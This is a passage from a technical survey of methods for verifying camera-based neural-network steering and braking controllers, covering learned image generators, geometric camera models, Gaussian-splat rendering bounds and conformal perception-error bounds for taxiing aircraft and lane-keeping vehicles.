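With 2,000 samples and 95 percent confidence, the subtracted term is 3.0 percentage points, so the guaranteed probability can't exceed 97 percent even if every sample passes. The guarantee applies to starting states drawn from the same distribution as the samples and to a fixed number of steps. It doesn't identify which unsampled states are safe or prove that the vehicle settles near the line.

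Ma and colleagues penalise the controller during training when its calculated bounds on lateral deviation spread too quickly. They train it more often on the most difficult starting states and gradually lengthen the period they try to verify. In simulated taxiing, simulated lane following and a physical miniature city with a one-tenth-scale car, their method gave higher safety probabilities than three other safe-training methods.

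The generators' training data doesn't extend to the safety limits, which weakens the steering results. For taxiing, the data covers positions within 10 m of the line, while the limit is 12.5 m. For CARLA, the data covers 0.8 m and the limit is 1 m. A verified run can therefore pass through positions where the generator has no training images.

### What the latents should represent

These approaches differ in how they handle variation that the vehicle's state doesn't determine. Latents without preassigned meanings can capture variation that nobody listed in advance. When Ma and colleagues searched for the latents that best reproduced each test image, the average error fell quickly as they added more latents. This is a good argument for keeping some flexibility in the generator.

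The limits are hard to choose, as with the ±0.8 that Katz and colleagues used for taxiing. The ±0.01 used for braking is a more extreme case, where the proof looks strong because the narrow box leaves out most of the variation.

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) replaces the GAN with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images into a few latents and rebuild images from them. Akinwande and colleagues cite it among alternatives that they consider either unable to capture some of the camera's variation or too difficult to verify in closed loop. They don't include it in their fidelity comparison.

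Geng and colleagues argue that latents serve to create variety, while verification needs the precise image for each state. This argument is strong if the state determines the image. Otherwise, removing the latents shrinks the reachable set partly by leaving out images the camera can record.

Physical latents make the guarantee easier to understand because an operator can check, for example, whether the sun is between 0° and 90° above the horizon. However, the proof covers only the conditions the model includes. A model whose only latent is sun altitude cannot represent rain or fresh skid marks separately.

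For a runway, the most useful model would probably use physical latents for conditions an airport can monitor and include an allowance for the remaining difference between real and generated images. The allowance could not be based on average pixel error alone, because a small mark on the centerline can affect steering more than a large change in the grass.

### Redrawing the latents at every step

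All of these proofs that use latents let the latents take new values for each image. In the colour braking model, the sun can therefore jump from the horizon to directly overhead in 0.05 seconds, although Akinwande and colleagues kept its altitude fixed throughout each drive during training.

These jumps keep the proof sound and can only add false alarms. They probably add few for taxiing, because in the linearised loop, freely changing errors push the aircraft only 0.3 percent further than constant errors.

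Random simulation, by contrast, could make the aircraft look safer than it is if the simulator draws new latents for every image. The errors may then point in different directions and largely cancel. Real lighting usually persists, so a network that mislocates the line in low sun may err the same way in every frame.

A more realistic proof could treat the sun's altitude as a state variable that stays constant. Geng and colleagues do something similar in their revised braking task, where two constant variables represent uncertainty in road friction and brake wear. The extra dimensions require much more computation. After 800 seconds, their best method had still not decided 56 percent of the starting set.

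### The gap between the image model and the camera

Ma and colleagues state two conditions that a proof needs to close this gap. For every state and environment, the generator must be able to produce an image within a distance ε of what the camera records, and the verification must cover every image within ε of a generated one. They prove that if both conditions hold and the dynamics model is correct, the calculated reachable set contains every state the real vehicle can reach.

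Their evidence for the first condition is the average error on test images, which doesn't limit the largest error over all states and environments.

The first version of the paper by Geng and colleagues enlarged the final reachable set by a statistically measured bound on the gap between real and modelled runs. In CartPole, this reduced the share of successful starting cells that they could verify from 85 to 13 percent. The revised version certifies only the modelled system and leaves the transfer of those certificates to the real system for future work.

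Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their more faithful models on simulated images, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the image model to the camera it replaces.

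## Proofs that use the geometry of the scene

An equation can come close to describing what a camera records of a clean runway, though no equation covers everything a real camera might record. The centerline is a painted stripe on flat ground, so perspective geometry determines where it appears in an image taken from any position and heading. A formula can therefore model the camera in the closed loop, without a learned generator or latent variables.

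### From a range of positions to a range for each pixel

The pinhole model treats the camera as a single point through which all the light passes. A point z metres ahead of the camera and x metres to its right appears u pixels to the right of the image centre, where

u = f x / z

and f is the focal length in pixels. The same rule gives the vertical position. If the camera looks level, each row of pixels therefore shows flat ground at one distance z. When the aircraft is p metres to the right of the centerline with a heading of θ, the line crosses that row at

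u = −f (p / (z cos θ) + tan θ)

The minus sign puts the line in the left half of the picture.

For example, let f be 100 pixels and take the row that shows the ground 10 m ahead, where each pixel covers 10 cm. The stripe is 30 cm wide, or three pixels. The aircraft points straight down the runway and is between 2.0 and 2.2 m to the right of the stripe, so the middle of the stripe lies between 20 and 22 pixels left of centre. If a pixel's brightness is the share of it that the stripe covers, the row looks like this:

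| Pixels left of centre | Brightness at 2.0 m | At 2.1 m | At 2.2 m | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 22 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |

Every other pixel in the row stays at 0. The ranges in the last column form an interval image, which contains every picture the camera could take from these positions, along with some it could never take, such as a row with all five pixels white.

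The effect of those extra pictures depends on the network. Suppose a simple network multiplies each pixel's brightness by the pixel's distance from the centre, adds the results and divides by three. It gives exactly the right position for every real picture. But for the interval image, a tool has to allow for any estimate from 0.7 m (only pixel 21 white) to 3.5 m (all five pixels white).

Linear bounds are tighter because they limit each pixel by straight-line functions of p instead of fixed numbers, so the tool can account for pixel 19 darkening as pixel 22 brightens. In the example, they reduce the apparent estimation error from ±1.5 m to ±0.7 m. If the tool also splits the interval at 2.1 m, the linear bounds become exact because each pixel then changes at a constant rate. The interval image for the first half still allows estimates from 1.37 to 2.73 m.

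### A camera made of ReLUs

In *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), Santa Cruz and Shoukry turned this kind of calculation into a neural network for an aircraft that lands using a camera. The example above suggests why this is possible. If the edge of the stripe reaches t pixel widths past a pixel's border, the pixel's brightness is ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. A ReLU network can't reproduce the division by distance exactly, so that step must be handled separately.

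Santa Cruz and Shoukry modelled the runway edges as line segments, encoded the camera as a ReLU network and joined that network to the controller. Katz and colleagues had joined their image generator to the steering network in the same way, but they trained the generator, whereas Santa Cruz and Shoukry derived the camera network's weights from geometry. The images had 16 by 16 pixels, twice as many as TinyTaxiNet's input.

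The aircraft in the example changes only its pitch, altitude and distance from the runway, so the result doesn't bound lateral deviation. The model also leaves out image noise, and the method scales badly with the number of pixels.

### Positions that share one picture

Habeeb, Deka and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, calculated which camera positions produce a given image. If the camera always faces the same way, a corner of an object at distance d stays in the same pixel column while the camera moves within a strip d/f wide. Similar limits apply to vertical movement. The positions that satisfy the limits for every corner in the scene form an image-invariant region, in which the camera records the same image.

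The algorithm runs the network once for each region and applies the resulting command to every position in it, so it doesn't need to analyze the network's internals. It then moves the whole region forward according to the vehicle's motion, splits it into new invariant regions, and repeats until every piece has passed the target or one has hit an object. The answer is exact for the modelled scene, so an "unsafe" result is never a false alarm.

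This precision requires a lot of computation. The paper illustrates the method with a camera 1,920 pixels wide, whose focal length works out at about 2,680 pixels. A strip for a corner 10 m away is only 3.7 mm wide, and each additional corner adds more cuts. The number of regions also grows exponentially with the number of steps. On a model of a road-following drone, the basic algorithm was effective in scenes of around 100 triangles.

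A later version uses interval images to handle scenes with tens of thousands of edges. *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues, 2024) gives each pixel a range of depths as well as colours. In its example, a red triangle is 10 to 10.5 m away and a green one is 20 to 20.5 m away. If red covers a pixel from every position in the region, the algorithm can discard green because the green triangle is always behind the red one. If red covers the pixel from only some positions, the pixel's range has to include red, green and the white background.

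The verification tool α,β-CROWN then finds which commands, such as left, straight or right, the network could give for the interval image. If one of the resulting paths hits an object, the algorithm traces the collision back to the positions that could have led to it, splits those positions into smaller regions and recalculates the images. It repeats this until it confirms the collision or rules it out.

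These results are the closest to a geometric proof of lane keeping, since the controller chooses left or right from the image at every step. But the vehicle slides sideways without turning, so it has no heading error. If it could turn, the limits would include cos θ and tan θ, and the flat-sided regions that the first method relies on would become curved. The proofs also cover a different property, that the vehicle reaches its target without a collision, but the same search could check a limit on sideways distance because it already calculates every position the vehicle can reach.

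### Separate bounds for each moving object

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, used linear pixel bounds in closed loop. They divide the picture into objects and give each one its own movement. In CartPole, for instance, the cart and the pole are separate objects. A mask records which pixels an object fills, and for a single object the final picture is

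mask × object colour + (1 − mask) × background colour

Further objects go on top in the same way.

A tool called DeepG samples the possible movements to find close linear bounds for each object and its mask, then refines the bounds until they are guaranteed to hold. A modified version of the bounding method CROWN handles the products in the blending formula and carries the pixel bounds through the controller to give a range of actions. The dynamics model combines this range with the range of states to bound the next state. In the published algorithm, this step pairs every state with every action in the range, so it has the same one-step error that Cai and colleagues removed for taxiing.

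The tests covered CartPole, a pendulum and a two-link arm called Acrobot. The controllers had six fully connected layers and took colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers, as input. At that size, bounding the image took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for CartPole and 26 for Acrobot. The reachable sets remained useful for several steps but became looser with each one. They also tended to be looser at higher resolution, although each resolution had its own trained controller, which may explain some of the difference.

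A centerline would probably suit this framework. When an aircraft moves sideways, each row of the ground shifts in proportion to its distance below the horizon, so the stripe tilts in the image. However, Estornell and colleagues didn't test a road or runway task. Geometry can also guide the design of the estimator, which is the aim of *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026).

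### Bounding every view of a reconstructed place

Drawing a real airport triangle by triangle would take a lot of work. Gaussian splatting avoids this by representing a scene as many small, coloured, translucent blobs, which software fits to photographs. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calculates colour bounds that hold for every picture a camera could take of such a scene from a range of positions and directions.

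A pixel's colour is the sum of the blobs' colours, each weighted by its own opacity and by how much light gets past the blobs in front of it:

colour = Σᵢ cᵢ aᵢ × (product of 1 − aⱼ over every blob j in front of i)

Here c is a blob's colour and a is its opacity at that pixel. The usual software first sorts the blobs by distance. If the camera's position is uncertain, several orders may be possible, and merging them counts some colours more than once. In extreme cases, the upper bound turns white. Li and colleagues avoid sorting by checking which blob in each pair is in front. In an example with three blobs, this reduced the upper bound on red from 0.653 to 0.575, and the highest value found by sampling was 0.574.

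The bounds are much looser in full scenes. In the table, the gap is the average distance between the upper and lower colour bounds. It ranges from 0 for an exact result to 1.73 for a pixel that could be anything from black to white. The sampled gap comes from random camera positions and directions, so it may be slightly too small. Positions are in each scene's own units.

| Scene | Camera range | Image size | Time | Proved gap | Sampled gap |
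|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport | Position ±0.5 | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Airport | One angle ±0.001 rad | 160 × 160 | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Tree stump | Position ±0.002 | 200 × 200 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Pine trees, range cut into 100 pieces | One direction ±10 | 72 × 72 | 48 min | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Pine trees, range cut into 200 pieces | One direction ±10 | 72 × 72 | 82 min | 0.41 | 0.18 |

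The range of angles in the second row is only about a quarter of the height of one cell in the taxiing grid. Even at 20 minutes per cell, bounding one view for each of the 16,384 cells would take about 230 days on one machine. The bounds would probably also be too loose to give a useful steering range.

Compared with interval images, the method was about 2 to 14 times faster in most tests and allows the camera to rotate, but its bounds were often looser for larger camera movements. All of these results are for single views. Li and colleagues didn't pass the bounded images to a steering network, and they leave closed-loop verification to future work.

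### Painting a marking into the scene

A geometric model makes it easy to add a known marking. Take the simple network from the first example and paint a second white stripe, 10 cm wide, parallel to the centerline and 1 m to its right. The network can't tell the two stripes apart, so its estimate becomes

p̂ = p + (p − 1)/3

The steering law stops correcting when the aircraft points straight ahead and the estimate is zero. The estimate is now zero at p = 0.25 m, so the aircraft settles 25 cm to the right of the centerline. If the stripe has a constant but unknown brightness b between 0 and 1, the aircraft settles b/(3 + b) metres off the line, which is still at most 25 cm. A trained network might react much more strongly to the stripe, but the proof would work the same way.

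No published work appears to have placed an adversarial marking in a geometric model and proved a steering property. The closed-loop proofs use scenes without tampering. In the experiments closest to a drawn marking, Li and colleagues kept the camera still and varied the scene. They changed the red value of two trees by up to 0.5, moved the trees by up to 1 m and altered their opacity. They obtained valid bounds on the image each time, but the experiments did not include a controller.

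A proof that covers every possible marking in a given area would be harder, because each part of the area would need its own range of colours. Giving the attacker more freedom widens the pixel bounds.

### What the drawing leaves out

With a geometric model, engineers can list exactly which conditions a proof covers. If the scene contains no shadows, the proof doesn't cover shadows.

Adding the missing conditions takes effort and loosens the bounds. The general formula used by Estornell and colleagues can scale every pixel's brightness and shift it by a constant, but their experiments include only movement. These brightness terms would cover a uniform change in exposure, but not a shadow across the centerline or a reflection in a puddle. Modelling worn paint would require many small patches, each with its own range of colours.

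Gaussian splats capture real clutter, but only as it was at the time of the photographs. The bounds apply to the reconstruction learned from those photographs, so they may not cover what the camera would record at the real airport.

Habeeb and colleagues cite track tests by Fremont and others to support the use of synthetic scenes. In those tests, 62.5 percent of the behaviours that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3 percent of the safe ones stayed safe. Simulation is therefore informative, but about one in fifteen of the behaviours that looked safe in simulation were unsafe on the track.

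## Error bounds measured from data and fed into a proof

A geometric proof covers only the conditions that engineers model in the scene. Another approach uses error limits measured from data instead of modeling images in the proof. Engineers run the real perception system at many known positions and headings, compare its estimates with the true values, and define a set of possible outputs for each state. These sets replace the network in the proof, so the network can be any size. But the sets are based on samples, so the proof applies to the real vehicle only if new images resemble the recorded ones.

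In an early example, *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Perception Models and Control*, Ghosh, Ravanbakhsh and Seshia inferred simple models of perception from data and designed controllers that tolerate perception errors. One of their two case studies was lane keeping, with a classical vision system instead of a neural network.

### A lane-keeping vehicle with LaneNet

*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) is the study closest to ordinary lane keeping. It simulates a small electric vehicle, the Polaris GEM e2, driving at 2.8 m/s along a straight lane 4 m wide, and uses a full-size lane detector, LaneNet. LaneNet takes colour images of 512 by 256 pixels, which contain about 3,000 times as many input values as TinyTaxiNet's images. It marks the pixels that belong to lane lines, and further software fits curves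 to them and calculates the lateral deviation and heading error.

The vehicle uses a Stanley controller, a standard steering law for road vehicles. With the signs used for the taxiing aircraft, it is

φ = −θ̂ − arctan(0.45 p̂ / v)

The controller updates ten times a second and can steer up to 35° either way. The vehicle counts as unsafe when the centre of its front axle is more than 2 m from the lane centre. At that point half the vehicle is already over the line, so the limit is generous.

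The law tolerates fairly large errors. If the position error never exceeds e_p and the heading error never exceeds e_θ, a vehicle that starts near the lane centre stays within

|p| ≤ e_p + (v/0.45) tan e_θ

Each degree of heading error adds about 11 cm to the limit on lateral deviation, compared with 59 cm for the taxiing aircraft. Errors of 1 m and 5° give a limit of 1.54 m, which is still inside the lane.

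If LaneNet's largest measured errors were put into this formula, a single wild estimate would spoil the proof for the whole lane. Hsieh and colleagues instead calculated how much error the vehicle can tolerate at each state, then measured how often LaneNet stays within that tolerance.

### How regression and safety define the set

The method divides positions within 1.2 m of the lane centre and headings within 15° into a grid. Each cell has its own set of allowed outputs, which is a disc in the plane of estimated position and heading.

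Linear regression sets the centre of the disc by predicting LaneNet's average output from the true position and heading. If LaneNet tends to place the vehicle 10 cm too far left in some cell, the centre shifts by 10 cm, so the disc has to cover only the scatter around that bias.

Safety sets the radius. The proof uses a single number to measure how far the vehicle is from perfect tracking:

V = √(p² + θ²), with p in metres and θ in radians

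V is at most 1.23 at any start in the grid, so if V never increases, the vehicle stays within 1.23 m of the lane centre. An output is therefore unsafe if the steering it causes would make V larger at the next step. An optimisation program searches all states in the cell for the unsafe output nearest to the centre of the disc, and the method sets the disc's radius slightly smaller than the distance to that output.

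Suppose the vehicle is 1.2 m off centre and pointing straight ahead, and LaneNet has no bias there. Steering towards the lane centre reduces V and steering away increases it. The nearest output that causes steering away is about 0.19 from the correct one. The disc therefore allows a heading error of up to about 11° or a position error of up to 19 cm.

The limit on position is much stricter than it needs to be. With an exact heading estimate, the position estimate could be wrong by up to 1.2 m before the vehicle steered the wrong way. The disc excludes these harmless errors because it treats a metre and a radian as equal. Hsieh and colleagues note that the method also works with other shapes, and an ellipse stretched along the position axis would fit better here.

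They then put the sets into the vehicle's C code and checked it with CBMC, a tool that proves properties of C programs. Checking the code matters because it can differ from the equations behind it. For example, the C version of the steering law uses a different arctangent function to avoid dividing by zero.

The proof has a gap at the edge of the grid. Suppose a vehicle is 1.2 m off centre and pointing 15° towards the lane centre. Even if LaneNet is unbiased, the disc allows outputs that turn the vehicle to about 16°, because V falls as the vehicle approaches the centre. The grid has no cell at 16°, so it has no measurements there. The induction would need a grid that covers every heading the allowed outputs can produce.

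### How often LaneNet stays inside the set

Hsieh and colleagues define the disc's precision as the share of real outputs that fall inside it. They collected at least 300 simulated images for each cell, sampling positions and headings uniformly within the cell. The images covered roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn.

They tried grids of 40, 80 and 160 cells, with heading steps of 6°, 3° and 1.5° respectively. All the cells are 30 cm wide. Precision rose with each refinement, and in the finest grid several cells exceeded 90 percent. Smaller cells help because a straight-line formula fits LaneNet's behaviour better over a short range, and because the radius no longer has to suit the worst state in a large cell. Calculating the sets for a whole grid took 5 to 23 minutes.

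Precision also rose when the test images came only from the two-lane road. LaneNet's outputs varied less there, so more of them fitted inside the same disc.

The lowest values were around the lane centre, where the vehicle is safest. V is zero when the vehicle is perfectly centred and aligned, so any error in the estimate increases it. The disc therefore shrinks to almost nothing, and LaneNet's output almost never falls inside it. In some of these cells, the bias alone was enough to make the centre of the disc unsafe.

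To fix this, Hsieh and colleagues allowed V to increase as long as it never exceeded 1.27, which still keeps the vehicle within 1.27 m of the lane centre. This removed the low-precision cells around the centre, but precision stayed low in two corners of the grid, where the vehicle is far from the centre and pointing away from it.

The pattern also depends on the measure of tracking error. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, compared three measures with the same vehicle and network. Lateral deviation alone produced a band of low precision along the whole centreline, while the angle inside the Stanley law produced a diagonal band. Low precision can therefore result from an overly strict requirement in the proof rather than from poor perception by LaneNet.

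The 2022 study applied the method to a farm robot that drives between rows of crops, with a different network and a limit of 0.38 m. The same patterns appeared. (Anyone who reuses the robot's unsafe set should replace the "and" in its formula with "or". As printed, the robot is unsafe only if it exceeds both the distance limit and the heading limit.)

### Why precision is not a probability of safety

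Hsieh and colleagues warn that a precision of 90 percent doesn't mean the vehicle stays in its lane 90 percent of the time, because they don't know how their test images relate to the positions, roads and light that a real vehicle would encounter. Their tests weight every state in a cell equally, while a real vehicle spends most of its time near the lane centre.

Precision is also a per-image figure, and a 10-second drive uses 100 images. If each output has a 90 percent chance of falling inside its disc and the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 do is about 1 in 40,000.

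Real errors are also unlikely to be independent. The tests mix six combinations of road and light. If LaneNet failed on every image of a six-lane road at dawn and on no other images, its precision would be 83 percent, but a vehicle on that road at dawn would get a bad estimate every time.

On the other hand, a single output outside the disc rarely causes an accident. V may grow during the next tenth of a second, but the vehicle moves at most 28 cm in that time. Precision can therefore overstate or understate the vehicle's safety.

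The number of images also limits how accurate the measurement is. With 300 images in a cell, the true precision is, with 90 percent confidence, at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured value. That confidence applies to one cell at a time. For the lower bound to hold in all 160 cells at once with the same confidence, the margin would have to be about 11 points.

Hsieh and colleagues also replaced LaneNet's outputs with random outputs from the discs and drove the simulated vehicle with those. Over 50 runs of 3 seconds each, the average tracking error was close to that of the real system, so the discs describe typical behaviour reasonably well. But the test is weak evidence about the worst case, because random outputs tend to cancel from one step to the next and 3 seconds covers only about 8 m of road.

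### Perception contracts at run time

Later work calls such a set-valued description a perception contract. The contract must meet two conditions, which *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) calls conformance and correctness. Conformance means that the real perception system's output is always in the set for the current state. Correctness means that the vehicle stays within its safe region for any output in the set. Hsieh and colleagues proved correctness and measured conformance.

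A contract gives the possible outputs for a known state, but in a moving vehicle only the output is available. Miao and colleagues therefore invert the contract to find which true states could have produced the current estimate. The controller then acts as if the vehicle were in the riskiest of them. For example, if the camera-based estimate is that a car is 20 m behind another vehicle, and the true distance could be anything from 14 to 23 m, the controller brakes as it would at 14 m.

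They prove that this keeps the vehicle safe if the contract conforms. The proof also assumes that a command that is safe in the riskier of two states is safe in the other. This is natural for braking, since a braking command that is safe at a distance of 14 m is also safe at 23 m. The assumption fails for steering when the possible states lie on both sides of the lane, because a hard left turn that may keep a vehicle at the right-hand edge in the lane would push one at the left-hand edge out of it. The theorem therefore supports lateral safety only when the uncertainty is small enough that the required steering direction is clear.

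In practice, the possible states came from a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, rather than from a proved contract. Querying it repeatedly for each estimate gave a spread of possible states. The network was trained on about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates from three hours of driving in the CARLA simulator.

The tests covered 54 scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. A scenario failed if the car left its lane or hit the vehicle ahead. With the true state in place of the camera estimate, the car was safe in all 54. With LaneNet and an object detector, it was safe in the nine scenarios with clear skies and failed in all 45 with fog and rain. The correction made the car safe in 33 of those 45, and the car took on average 2.8 percent longer to finish than with the true state.

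Miao and colleagues traced the other 12 failures to a lack of conformance, meaning that the true state lay outside the set of possible states. On data from scenarios not used in training, the set of possible states contained the true state 91.2 percent of the time. Nine of these failures occurred with a pure-pursuit controller, which steers towards a point on the path ahead, and three with a Stanley controller. The third controller, which uses a simple geometric rule, had none in the same weather on the same roads.

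### Bounds for whole runs

Conformal prediction replaces the measured share with a guarantee about new data. Suppose engineers record 99 runs and note the largest perception error in each one. If a 100th run comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to take any place when all 100 runs are ranked. It therefore has a 95 percent chance of being among the 95 smallest, so the 95th smallest of the recorded values is a valid 95 percent bound. In general, for N runs and an allowed failure rate of α, the bound is the recorded value with rank

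(N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The argument requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change how likely the data is. Independent runs with the same vehicle, controller, route and range of conditions meet this requirement. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve or any other known distribution.

Each image in a run resembles the one before, so the images are not exchangeable and each run has to count as a single sample. The guarantee then covers all the images in a new run jointly.

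Unlike the error limit in the induction, a conformal bound only has to hold at the states a new run visits. With 95 percent probability, all the errors in that run are within the bound, and the calculated reachable sets then contain the whole run. Both the data and the guarantee are specific to one controller and one way of choosing starting states. A new controller would lead to other states, so engineers would have to record new runs.

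Engineers could also use these recordings to bound lateral deviation without the proof, by ranking the runs by their largest deviation and taking the 95 percent bound from that ranking. However, that bound may no longer apply if later errors last longer or all push the same way, even if they are no larger. The proof would still apply because it allows any sequence of errors within the error bound.

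### Why the bound should depend on the state

A single bound for the whole run has to cover the largest error anywhere on the route. Suppose the taxiing network's position error can reach 1.5 m when the aircraft is more than 2 m from the centerline, but only 0.3 m when it is closer. With the single bound of 1.5 m, the proof can't show that the aircraft gets closer than about 1.5 m to the centerline. With separate bounds, the proof first shows that the aircraft comes within 2 m, where the smaller bound applies, and then that it settles within about 0.3 m.

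Earlier conformal methods let the bound change with time. This helps only if every run reaches the difficult places at the same time. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) argue in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* that error usually depends on the state instead. For instance, motion blurs the image at high speed, whether that occurs early or late in the run.

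Their method divides the states into regions and records each run's largest error in each region. It then calculates a conformal bound for each region and splits the total failure allowance among them. With seven regions and a total allowance of 5 percent, each region gets about 0.7 percent, so its bound must cover 99.3 percent of runs, and a finite bound requires at least 139 runs. Using more regions separates easy states from difficult ones better, but each region's bound must then cover a larger share of runs.

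A search algorithm chooses the boundaries between regions. It favours low bounds in regions that the system visits often or early, because an early error spreads through all later steps of the reachable-set calculation. Waite and colleagues used 500 runs to choose the regions and a separate 1,500 to set the bounds, because reusing the same runs for both would have undermined the guarantee.

### Mountain Car and the racing car

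Waite and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a weak car has to roll back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from an image, and the controller received the true speed. The car started near position −0.5, and its goal was at 0.45. The table gives the largest reachable set over 90 steps at 95 percent confidence.

| Regions | Equal widths | Best search method | Computing time with search |
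|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.939 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.883 | 0.456 | 2,405 s |
| 3 | 0.406 | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| 4 | 0.230 | 0.168 | 2,261 s |
| 5 | 0.520 | 0.163 | 2,729 s |
| 6 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 3,323 s |
| 7 | 0.203 | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

The time-based method gave a largest set of 0.225 in 1,044 seconds. Using seven well-chosen regions roughly halved that size but took five times as long. Using two regions gave worse results than the time-based bounds, even with the search. With equal widths, the set more than doubled when the number of regions rose from four to five, so the position of the boundaries matters as much as their number.

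The 95 percent guarantee applies to starting positions from −0.55 to −0.45, but the sets in the table start from the middle fifth of that range. All the failures could come from that fifth, so the guarantee for those starts alone is only 75 percent.

In their later paper, Geng and colleagues let each region have a different share of the failure allowance. They can lower the bound in a region with large errors by giving it a bigger share, taken from regions with small errors, where the bound rises only a little. They also extended the regions to two dimensions, which a steering problem with position and heading would need.

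Using more regions slows the reachable-set calculation. When a set overlaps several regions, the tool has to follow each part separately with its own error bound, so the number of sets can grow at every step. Geng and colleagues merge nearby sets into one larger set, which loosens the result slightly but can allow a calculation to finish when it otherwise couldn't.

They tested the method on Mountain Car and a one-tenth-scale racing car, and report significantly smaller reachable sets than the time-based method on both. The racing car is closer to lane keeping because it has to steer, but it uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light, instead of a camera. The result shows that the method can handle more state variables, but it doesn't establish a bound on lateral deviation for a vehicle that steers by camera.

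Some regions contain no recorded states. Geng and colleagues suggest merging each of these with the neighbouring region that has the lowest bound. The guarantee still holds, because a new run is unlikely to enter a region that no recorded run visited. But the bound doesn't measure how large the errors are there. For lane keeping, the empty regions would probably be those near the lane edge, which the vehicle reaches only after something else has gone wrong.

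### Worst-case estimates and substitute controllers

Reachable-set tools are not the only way to use an error bound. RoVer-CoRe, a method published in November 2025, uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and assumes that the estimate is off by no more than a fixed amount. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability treats the problem as a game in which an opponent chooses the error at every moment to do the most harm. For each state x, it calculates the smallest distance to the edge that the opponent can force within a time t. In small time steps, the rule is

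margin(x, t) = the smaller of (distance to the edge at x) and (lowest margin(next x, t − Δt) over all allowed errors)

A state is safe if its margin stays above zero. This calculation requires only the steering angle for each possible estimate, not the controller's internal workings. It also keeps the connection between the error and the vehicle's response, which looser methods lose by treating the two as unrelated. Computers usually solve it on a grid of states, so it suits taxiing, which has two variables, much better than a system with ten.

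The proof guarantees its result only if the error bound holds. Geng and colleagues criticise earlier Hamilton-Jacobi work on vision-based controllers for choosing its bound by hand, which rules out a formal guarantee. A conformal bound could replace the hand-chosen one, and the result would then hold with the same probability as the bound.

All these methods need a network that estimates the state. Some networks instead turn an image directly into a steering angle, so there is no position estimate to compare with the true position. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2024) replaces such an image-based controller with several small controllers that take the state as input. A verification tool can analyse the small controllers, and the method then enlarges the result to allow for how they differ from the original.

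In the linearised loop, a steering error of 1° can move the taxiing aircraft 1.355 m from the line. If the small controllers always stay within 0.5° of the original, the proof has to add an allowance of about 0.7 m to the deviation it calculates for them, which is nearly half of Boeing's 1.5 m. As with perception error, the 0.5° would come from sampled data, so the final guarantee would depend on those samples.

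### When deployment differs from the data

Every method in this family assumes that the recorded data resembles the conditions the vehicle will meet. In tests by Miao and colleagues, networks that succeeded in all nine clear-weather scenarios failed in all 45 scenarios with fog and rain. An error bound measured only from the clear-weather runs would not have held in fog.

Small differences between recorded and future runs weaken the guarantee gradually. Suppose 90 percent of future runs resemble the recorded ones and the other 10 percent take place in unrecorded conditions. A 95 percent bound is then guaranteed to hold in only 85.5 percent of future runs, because it could fail in every run under the new conditions.

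Waite and colleagues present their Mountain Car test as handling unfamiliar noise. They trained the perception network on images with altered contrast, then added blur. But the runs used to set the error bounds also contained the blur, so the test shows that the bounds can account for a network's errors on images unlike its training data. It doesn't show that the bounds still hold if conditions change after engineers have set them. Waite and colleagues leave that case, which includes moving from simulation to a real vehicle, to future work.

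One response is to check the guarantee again before relying on it. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a model of perception from sample runs, proves a safety property, and then tests the guarantee offline in the setting where the system will operate. This test can show that a new airport or season needs new bounds, but it can't cover conditions that appear only later.

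Exchangeability means that the next run is no different in kind from the recorded ones. An attacker deliberately violates this assumption by choosing a marking that causes an error the recorded runs don't contain, so the bound's chosen probability, whether 95 or 99.9 percent, doesn't apply to the attacked run. Adding attacked runs to the data doesn't solve this, since the attacker can look at the new bound and design another marking.

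The attacker may be able to break the bound without altering anything. Under a 95 percent guarantee, up to one run in twenty can break the bound, and those runs may share a cause, such as low sun on one stretch of road. Someone who can choose when and where the vehicle drives could then make every run happen under those conditions.

The motion part of the argument still holds under attack. With exact heading estimates, the lane-keeping vehicle's axle centre would reach the lane edge only if a steady position error reached 2 m. If the position estimates were exact instead, it would take a steady heading error of about 18°. A certificate that a patch's effect stays below these values at every state along the route could replace the measured bound. The LaneNet study has no such certificate, and its images contain no tampering.

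## Computing the probability of leaving the taxiway

A measured error bound gives the largest error a proof has to allow for, but not how often smaller errors occur. Păsăreanu and colleagues used error frequencies to compute the probability that Boeing's full-size TaxiNet steers an aircraft off the taxiway. They replaced the camera and the network with tables of how often TaxiNet mistakes one position or heading for another. The tables have 34 entries in total, regardless of the network's size.

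### From a table of mistakes to a Markov chain

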